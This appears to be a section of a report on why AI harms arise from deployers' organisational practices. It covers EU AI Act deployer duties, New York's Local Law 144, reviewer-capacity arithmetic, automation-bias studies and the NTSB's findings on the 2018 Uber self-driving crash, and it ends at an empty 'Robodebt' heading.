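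That question is directly about capacity, but the project team answers it itself. The team enters each risk and its planned response in a workbook, but does not have to attach a staffing plan or show anyone the budget. A team under pressure to launch could therefore answer "yes" without showing that it has the capacity. The Government Digital Service encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it.

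The scoring method also has problems. A team rates each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiplies the two. Suppose the benefits office is almost certain to freeze some honest claimant's payments for three months, a likelihood of 5. Any delay of more than 24 hours in access to a service counts as catastrophic, so the impact is also 5 and the score is 25, the maximum. A two-day delay would get the same score. If the freeze also forces the claimant to spend £900, that cost counts as negligible, an impact of 1, because the lowest band covers anything under £1,000. A team may use the highest impact or a weighted average of several. Weighting the delay and the cost equally would lower the impact to 3 and the score to 15.

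Companies can also use the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, which rate severity by how many people are affected, how grave the harm is, and how far it can be put right. On that scale, a three-month loss of income would rank well above a two-day wait. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, most of them at Google, recommend the principles in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (2025). They base their advice on what practitioners repeatedly tell clients, not on a comparison of outcomes.

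The toolkit gives sample levels of *risk appetite*, meaning how much risk a department will accept. At the most cautious level, the department has no appetite for a project whose decisions anyone might contest. Taken literally, this makes the appeal itself the risk, so a department could lower its risk by hiding the appeals form. That would defeat the purpose of the toolkit's own questions on accessible redress. Departments can replace the sample wording, and this part probably needs replacing.

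### The EU AI Act's duties on deployers

Among these texts, only the EU AI Act legally requires deployers to have the necessary capacity. Its main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. A system whose scores lead an office to freeze payments would probably count as high-risk.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Of the texts, this provision comes closest to addressing the caseworker's situation. If managers discipline caseworkers for overruling the score, those caseworkers arguably lack authority, even if their job descriptions grant it. But the article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, and it doesn't specify how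 many staff or how much time per file "support" requires. A court or regulator would have to decide whether the support was sufficient.

Most of the other duties in Article 26 involve action or notice:

- The deployer must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- It must monitor the system, warn the provider and the authorities of serious risks, and suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents one.
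- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.
- An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.
- A public authority must register its use, and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database.
- The deployer must tell people when such a system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

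The duty to warn the provider matters because, as Allison-Hope and colleagues note, it is the deployer who sees the real inputs and outputs.

Article 27 adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which some deployers must complete before first use. The requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool. The assessment must describe the deployer's own process, how long and how often it will use the system, who may suffer harm and what kind, how human oversight will work, and what the deployer will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

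These headings cover the deployment context, and they would bring the benefits office's freeze rule and its appeals queue into one document. The office has to describe its complaints arrangements, but it does not have to show that they work within a reasonable time. In similar cases it may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one the provider carried out. That saves effort when two offices are alike, but it risks the portability trap when the second office has half as many caseworkers.

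The penalties are uneven as well. Under the Act, a breach of Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act sets no such fine for breaching Article 27, so any penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national rules. Each member state also decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so a city benefits office might face no fine at all.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it in July 2026. Articles 26 and 27 belong to Chapter III, Section 3 of the Act. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and hiring, that section now applies from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains and the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms. The compliance guide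 *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the other changes:

| Duty on deployers | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff understanding of AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | In force, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 26 and 27 for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
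| Article 26 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, legislators moved the Annex III date because the technical standards and the bodies that check conformity were not ready. Those are mostly problems for providers. A deployer can give its caseworkers authority without a technical standard, but it needs the provider's instructions before it can follow them. The guide lists eleven changes to the Act, none to the content of Articles 26 or 27.

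Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff, and now requires them to take measures to support it. The guide describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That overstates the change a little, because the original wording already included the phrase "to their best extent". Still, an office that runs a training course will now find it easier to show compliance, even if its caseworkers learned nothing.

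### What happened when a rule took effect

Nobody can measure compliance with Article 26 before it applies, but New York City has enforced a much narrower rule, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

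The duty falls on the deployer, but the audit is an artefact-level assessment. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.6 may keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. In some circumstances the auditor may use data from other employers. The audit does not cover how recruiters treat the scores, how much time they have, or whether a rejected candidate can be reconsidered.

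Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required disclosures. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its recruiters' involvement takes the tool out of scope.

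Official enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. A complaint-based system was bound to struggle, because rejected candidates rarely know that a tool was involved. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

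Local Law 144 is a weak test of what stronger rules could do, because it is one city's law, with small fines and a narrow definition of the tools it covers. But it suggests that a duty on deployers produces little information when deployers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them and the regulator waits for complaints. Article 26 has wider coverage and larger fines, but deployers will still make the first judgement about whether their use is high-risk.

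*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), by Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, draws on twelve months of observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI ethics. The main obstacles were agreeing on common standards across a decentralised organisation, deciding what the audit covered, communicating internally, and measuring actual outcomes. These are familiar problems of corporate governance, and better metrics for the models would not have solved them. AstraZeneca volunteered for the audit, so a less willing company would presumably find it harder.

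Public bodies often lack the list of AI systems that NIST's framework would have them start with. When a member of Parliament asked in February 2026 whether the UK government keeps a register of AI systems, the minister, Ian Murray, pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Under the standard, departments publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public. The government was still phasing in this requirement. An assistant that helps an official draft a policy paper might never meet either condition, even if the paper later proves important.

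In November 2026 a freedom-of-information request showed that the UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). A ministry in that position would have trouble working out how much checking it expects of its staff, let alone whether they have time for it.

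The government's own guidance allows for this arrangement. For an inaccurate system, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests telling users that they rely on its output at their own risk and are responsible for verifying it. The toolkit classes this as "transference" of risk. It also lists training, monitoring and independent testing as remedies. But a warning is very easy to add, and if a department adopts only the warning, the risk passes to users, who have the least power to change the system.

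### How much of the claim survives

The claim that assessment stops at the developer holds for datasheets, model cards and most published testing. It is false for the management frameworks and for the AI Act. A narrower claim does survive, which is that these texts seldom make a deployer prove its capacity to anyone else:

| Text | Strongest expectation about the deployer's capacity | Who checks |
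|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Trained staff, and people assigned to deactivate a failing system | The deployer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Resources and competence for the management system | An outside auditor, if the deployer seeks a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assigned responsibility for the impact assessment | The deployer |
| UK toolkit | Authority, staff and budget for those managing the risk | The deployer |
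| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | National authorities, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Local Law 144 | None | An outside auditor, for the tool only |

One can defend this gap, because a benefits file and an X-ray need different amounts of time, and a general framework that fixed the minutes for either would soon be out of date. Allison-Hope and colleagues argue that laws should mostly set broad outcomes and processes, and leave detailed requirements to industry standards, which are easier to revise. On that view, Article 26 is right to require "support" and let somebody who knows the work decide how much.

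That only helps if somebody eventually sets the amount. Regulators in other fields do. English nurseries must keep to a minimum ratio of staff to children, and an inspector can count both. None of these texts gives a comparable figure for caseworkers reviewing fraud scores, and a deployer that never works one out can truthfully report that it has human oversight.

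## How do an organisation's practices turn a working model into a harmful system?

The benefits office could work out how many reviewers it needs. Suppose its software flags 120 claims a day and 60% of the flags are wrong. A proper check takes 15 minutes and each reviewer has six hours a day for checking, so one reviewer can check 24 claims and the office needs five to check all 120. With only two reviewers, 72 flags take effect unchecked each day. If 60% of those are wrong too, about 43 honest claimants have their payments frozen each day, even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

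Real reviewers do make mistakes, so a general formula needs a *catch rate*, the share of wrong flags that reviewers spot among those they check. Let *N* be the number of flags a day, *w* the share that are wrong, *r* the number of reviewers, *m* the minutes each one has, *t* the minutes a check takes and *c* the catch rate. Then:

wrong flags that pass each day = *wN* × (1 − *c* × min(1, *rm* / *tN*))

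The fraction *rm* / *tN* is the share of flags that the reviewers have time for, capped at 1 because nobody can check more flags than there are. As for the catch rate, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that people checking a coding agent's work caught 39% of its hidden mistakes. Fraud reviewers might do better or worse, but the figure gives a sense of how much the term matters:

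| Reviewers | Catch rate | Share of flags checked | Wrong flags that pass each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 43 |
| 2 | 39% | 40% | 61 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 39% | 100% | 44 |

Every row uses the same model, with the same AUC and error rates, including a false discovery rate of 60%. An assessor who examined only the model could not distinguish the office that wrongly freezes no payments from the one that wrongly freezes 61 a day.

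The formula leaves out the opposite mistake, in which a reviewer clears a fraudulent claim. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers wrongly overruled 10% of correct fraud flags, five reviewers would release about five fraudulent claims a day.

A better model would also help. If only 30% of the 120 flags were wrong, two perfect reviewers would let through 22 wrong ones instead of 43. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 tasks a day and 15 minutes a review, the first system would need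 four more reviewers than the second.

Managers who can't hire may tell the two reviewers to check everything, which leaves six minutes a file. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. With *κ* at five minutes, a 15-minute check catches 95% of errors and a six-minute check catches 70%. The two reviewers would then let through 22 wrong flags a day if they skimmed every file, compared with 45 if they spent 15 minutes on each of 48 files. Skimming is worse if a reviewer needs the first five minutes to open the file and read the claim's history, and still catches 95% of errors in 15 minutes. A six-minute check then has only one useful minute and catches about 26%, so 53 wrong flags a day get through. An office would have to test its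 own reviewers to learn which case it is in.

### How much reviewers catch

People who check automated output are prone to *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Many organisations depend on human checkers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

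Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, and in two it made a mistake that the automatic checks exposed. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

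The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager who asked them how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about which code was faulty. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have worked a little better, because they rated their thoroughness at an average of 4.14 out of 5 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed.

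Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so the gap overstates the extra time spent looking. Advanced programmers caught 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Such feedback might be a simple remedy, but there was no comparison group without it, so practice could explain the improvement.

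Reviewers also catch some types of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures presented as an AI's extractions from company reports, although the researchers had written them. Participants corrected 82% of spelling mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. Reviewers in a benefits office would probably also catch a mistyped income more often than a misapplied exemption.

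Beck and colleagues also tested two things that managers control. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy did not fall, but an office that makes reviewers write a justification only when they overrule the software should expect them to overrule it less often. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, but it was only 75 pence and participants may have doubted that they could win it.

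Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The group given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been larger.

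Experience gives people some protection against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with a simulated AI. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Such experiments may exaggerate the problem, because participants have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their work, and the studies that found bias under similar conditions found much less of it. The doctors' trial used professionals, but their patients were fictitious.

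Assistance can also improve review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the paperwork behind debt claims that courts decide without hearing from the debtor. An assistant that pointed them to the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by more than 25%. If a similar tool reduced the benefits office's check from 15 minutes to just over 11, two perfect reviewers would let through 34 wrong flags a day instead of 43. But faster checking isn't always more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants using a new interface found an agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

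### Who takes the blame

When a wrong flag passes review, the reviewer's name is on the file. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

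Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the affected part of the plant, so operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Elish accepts that this made the accident worse. But a filter had been clogging for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. The presidential commission described these wider problems, yet wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Newspapers mostly reported operator error.

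Kroll and colleagues describe six patterns, including "kick the can", in which an organisation leaves the hardest decisions to operators or users, who lack the time or information to make them well, and then treats the resulting harm as their mistake. Their AI example is a chatbot that recommends a dangerous combination of medicines and a nurse who gets the blame for not noticing. Elish applies the idea to the safety driver in Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018. The UK Ministry of Defence creates the conditions for this pattern by leaving staff to verify AI-written text, although nobody has reported an accident there.

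In the benefits office, a reviewer who has six minutes for each file signs 60 decisions a day. Even on the more favourable assumption about skimming, about 11 of those decisions wrongly freeze a payment. An investigator examining one of these files would find a missed document and a signature, but nothing about the manager who set the quota. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call for organisations to check whether reviewers have the time, evidence and authority they need, because without these the oversight is only nominal.

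### How an organisation gets into this position

The other five patterns help to explain why an organisation would run a review desk that cannot cope. In *poor risk perception*, managers underestimate a danger, often because the people who know about it are scattered across the organisation. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures below those its rockets were designed for. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied why the warnings failed, used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way an organisation comes to accept a degraded condition as normal when it causes no immediate, visible harm.

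Checks at a review desk could lapse in the same way. On a busy afternoon, a reviewer approves ten files unread, and about six of the flags are wrong. If only one in fifty wrongly frozen claimants makes a complaint that reaches the reviewer, there is an 89% chance that the reviewer hears about none of them. Skipping the check then seems harmless and becomes easier to repeat. Participants in the coding experiment showed a similar pattern over a much shorter period. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. With so few cases, this result is only suggestive.

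The best-documented example of poor risk perception in AI comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted each patient's future health costs and treated high costs as a sign of serious illness. But Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill White patients. They therefore received lower scores and were less likely to get help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer and colleagues, estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

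Cost looked like a good stand-in for health by some measures of accuracy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check because it predicted cost well. The mistake was deciding that cost could represent need. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests how several groups could have missed this: data scientists may not have realised how unequal access affects spending, compliance staff may not have known how to audit for disparities, and clinicians may have taken a low score at face value. This explanation is plausible, but investigators did not establish it, and the original study examined only one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

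The case also supports testing models. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, a test the provider could have run before selling the product. The organisational failure occurred when people chose what the model should predict, before any hospital used it, so every customer received a model with the same flaw.

Incentives can lead people to neglect a risk they understand. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the 737 MAX's new subsystem. In AI companies, they write, targets reward releases and growth while safety reviewers lack a veto. They document this less fully than the Boeing case, but Lijo's model of checking shows how incentives can lead to neglect even when nobody is careless.

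A reviewer who wants to minimise the total time spent on checking and errors should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute. In the model, this happens once the share of files with an undetected error falls to *κ* / (*C* − *R*), where *C* is the time lost to an error that gets through and *R* is the time needed to correct one that the reviewer finds, both in minutes. Lijo's example uses five minutes for *κ*, 600 for *C* and 10 for *R*, which gives 0.85%. With enough staff, the benefits office would reach this threshold by checking each file for about 21 minutes, and would let through roughly one wrong flag a day. But most of the 600 minutes may fall on the claimant, who has to find documents, borrow money and appeal. If the office counts only the 60 minutes it spends on the complaint, the threshold rises to 10%. It would then check each file for nine minutes and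 let through 12 wrong flags a day. It would also need only three reviewers instead of seven, which would lower its staffing costs.

The model's error rate does not appear in that fraction. Under Lijo's assumptions, a more accurate model mostly saves staff time on checks, and does not reduce the number of errors that get through until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

*Permanent rush* leaves people too little time to notice trouble. At Chernobyl, managers postponed a safety test for many hours so that the reactor could keep supplying factories that had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how dangerous the reactor had become. Kroll and colleagues see the same habit in AI companies that release unfinished "beta" products which other organisations soon rely on as infrastructure. A benefits office that built its daily work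 around such a product might have to accept a new version before anyone had checked whether it flagged more claims. If flags rose from 120 to 180 a day and the office still had two reviewers, the share they could check would fall from 40% to 27%.

Sometimes staff find the problem, but their organisation has a culture of *no bad news*. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test which showed that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank. The department then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. As an AI example, Kroll and colleagues cite former Meta employee Frances Haugen, who testified that the company had ignored its own researchers' findings about the effects of Instagram's engagement algorithm on teenage girls' mental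 health. The same thing could happen on a small scale in a benefits office if a team leader reported the number of files closed each week but not the number that reviewers had no time to read.

In the remaining pattern, *safe parts in an unsafe whole*, components that are each safe combine into an unsafe system, as the Mars Polar Lander illustrates. Kroll and colleagues also use Chernobyl as an example, because operators said they had followed procedures and investigators did not trace the disaster to any one failed component. AI systems that retrieve documents to support their answers can show the same pattern. Retrieval can reduce the number of invented facts, and a citation gives the reader something to check. But Kasneci and Kasneci warn that the cited passage may not support the conclusion, even though its presence makes the answer look well founded. Readers who see the citation and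 don't open it may check the answer less than they would have without one.

The patterns are loosely defined, since one accident can illustrate two of them. Kroll and colleagues also started from disasters and looked back for their causes. Many organisations rush and discourage bad news without ever having a catastrophe, and nobody has counted them. The patterns are a useful list of things to look for, but they don't show how likely an organisation with one of these habits is to cause harm.

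### Do more safeguards help?

Organisations can respond to wrong freezes by adding another check, but safety researchers have argued since the 1980s about when this works. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that some accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and are *tightly coupled*, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. Such accidents may be rare, but no amount of care will rule them out. An extra safety device also adds interactions of its own. Three Mile Island had at least two of every safety system. Two days before the accident, however, workers tested some valves to confirm that the backup supply of cooling water worked, then left them closed by mistake, which blocked the supply.

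Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* studied places such as aircraft carriers, where serious accidents seemed less common than Perrow's theory would suggest. They attribute this to staff treating small anomalies as information, reporting their own errors without fear of punishment, and having partly overlapping duties so that they can check one another. The two camps can accept the same account of Challenger but interpret it differently. A high-reliability researcher can point out that NASA lacked these practices, while a follower of Perrow can reply that pressure to launch will eventually wear them down in most organisations. The evidence doesn't easily settle the disagreement, because a long run without accidents could reflect good practice or good luck.

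Nancy Leveson, an engineer, distinguishes reliability from safety here, since staff can follow a bad rule reliably. She wants engineers to model the whole system, identify the states that can lead to a loss, and remove those states or design controls for them. Joshua Kroll's essay in The Regulatory Review, *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase*, similarly criticises AI governance that answers each problem with a separate control. He argues that this adds complexity and gives managers an illusion of control, while nobody asks whether a different goal or method would avoid the risk altogether.

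At the review desk, an added safeguard can backfire simply by taking up staff time. Suppose the office has five reviewers, each with a catch rate of 39%, and a manager decides that every file needs two signatures. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, the pair catches 63% of the wrong flags it checks. But each file now takes twice as much staff time, so the office can check only half the files, and the number of wrong flags that pass rises from 44 a day to 49. With ten reviewers, the same rule would cut the number to 27.

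It is also optimistic to assume that checks fail independently. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges that shared so many errors that they were equivalent to about two independent votes. Checks that differ from one another do better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, which would probably also increase with more reviewers.

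A warning system can help people resist automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This supports the high-reliability view that well-designed cross-checks work, at least when people make one decision at a time and nothing else is going wrong.

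Leveson's approach would start with the freeze rule. If the office kept paying each claimant until a reviewer confirmed the flag, two reviewers with a catch rate of 39% would wrongly freeze about 18 payments a day, compared with 61 under the old rule, and the office would not have to hire anyone. However, about 29 of the 72 unread flags each day concern real fraud, and the office would keep paying those claims until someone reviewed them. Requiring another signature would not have raised the question of whether this trade-off is acceptable, on which managers and claimants may disagree.

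The new rule works partly because it loosens the coupling, giving people time to act before a flag does damage. Organisations that let AI agents act without approval are tightening it. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that when an agent can change records or permissions, a small misreading can set off steps that nobody can reverse. Such a deployment is more like Perrow's reactor than a team of caseworkers is, and his pessimism about added safeguards applies more strongly to it.

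## What have investigations and incident records found?

The safety theories of Perrow and Leveson draw on accidents that investigators had examined closely, often with the power to demand documents and question staff. Few AI system failures have been investigated this way. One exception is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to report on it.

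### The death in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing self-driving software in modified Volvo cars. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Late one evening, one of these cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was crossing the car's path. Even if it had classified her as a pedestrian, it could not have predicted that she might cross outside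 a crosswalk.

The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and so that the operator could take over. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was designed not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds. Records from her phone showed it was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

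These are serious faults in the software, and a test with jaywalking pedestrians could have exposed some of them. But Uber knew that the software was unfinished. Until it improved, public safety depended on other safeguards, and Uber had removed or neglected several of them:

| Safeguard | Before the crash | After testing resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own automatic braking | Switched off during tests | Left on |
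| Uber's emergency braking | Delayed, and withheld if it could not prevent the crash | Allowed to soften a crash, with the delay phased out |
| Second operator in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | Restored |
| Camera facing the operator | Supervisors rarely reviewed the video | Live alerts when the operator looks away |
| Safety management | An extra duty for the head of operations, who had no experience of it | A separate department with experienced staff |

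Uber had reasons for these decisions. Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's, a problem Uber later solved by changing the frequency. A new tablet had made it easier to log events, so one operator could do the work of two and Uber could put more cars on the road. But no one's main job at Uber was to assess how much protection remained after all the changes.

Uber also had some warning. Its instructors used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, whom the software couldn't anticipate. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They fired nine and retrained the others, but usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible offence. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Uber's cars in Tempe had crashed before, and that Arizona's oversight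 committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice.

A long run of uneventful trips may have been falsely reassuring. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. American traffic kills about one person per 100 million miles driven. A fleet one hundred times as dangerous would still have a 57% chance of driving 560,000 miles without killing anyone.

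### The dispute over the probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to pay less attention. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and the decision of the pedestrian, who had drugs in her blood, to cross where she did.

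One can reasonably argue that the operator was the main cause of the crash. She broke a rule that Uber had taught her and spent about a third of the trip looking down. If she had been watching the road, she would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

The human-factors writer Marc Green thinks this conclusion contradicts the analysis behind it. He points out in *Death By Uber 4* that the Board had explained at length that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. This operator had completed the route 73 times. If the job made inattention predictable, he argues, the cause lies in the circumstances and with those who created them. He suspects the Board was following an old convention in transport safety that treats the last event before a crash as the probable cause and anything earlier as a contributing factor.

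Green places some of the blame on Uber, but he also says the pedestrian's behaviour was probably the major cause of her death. Automation complacency better explains why a driver's attention would wander than why a driver would stream a television programme for an entire trip.

Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman at the time, described the causes in a different order. He told the 2019 hearing that the actions of the software and the operator were "symptoms of a deeper problem", as NDTV reported. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the organisation.

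Jennifer Homendy, who was a member of the Board when it adopted the Tempe report and now chairs it, has since stated the principle more strongly. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision over the Potomac* (2026), she said that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". She did not mention Tempe, but one of her examples was SpaceShipTwo, an experimental spacecraft that broke up in 2014. The Board found that the probable cause of that accident was the builder's failure to protect against a single human error. It could have written a similar statement of probable cause about Uber without changing any of its findings of fact.

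Several changes might each have prevented the crash, so more facts about it would not settle how to rank its causes. An attentive operator would probably have stopped in time. Volvo's simulations suggested that its own braking system might have avoided the collision or reduced its force, and a British test centre got similar results with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A second employee in the car might have objected to the operator's phone use. When each of several conditions was necessary for the crash, which one to call *the* cause depends on why one is being chosen.

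Prosecutors need to know who broke a rule. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This partly fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, although the operator had more control over her actions than the term usually implies. Preventing another crash requires knowing which conditions will recur. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, addressed its six recommendations to Uber, federal and state authorities, and an association of vehicle administrators, and none to operators.

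### Robodebt

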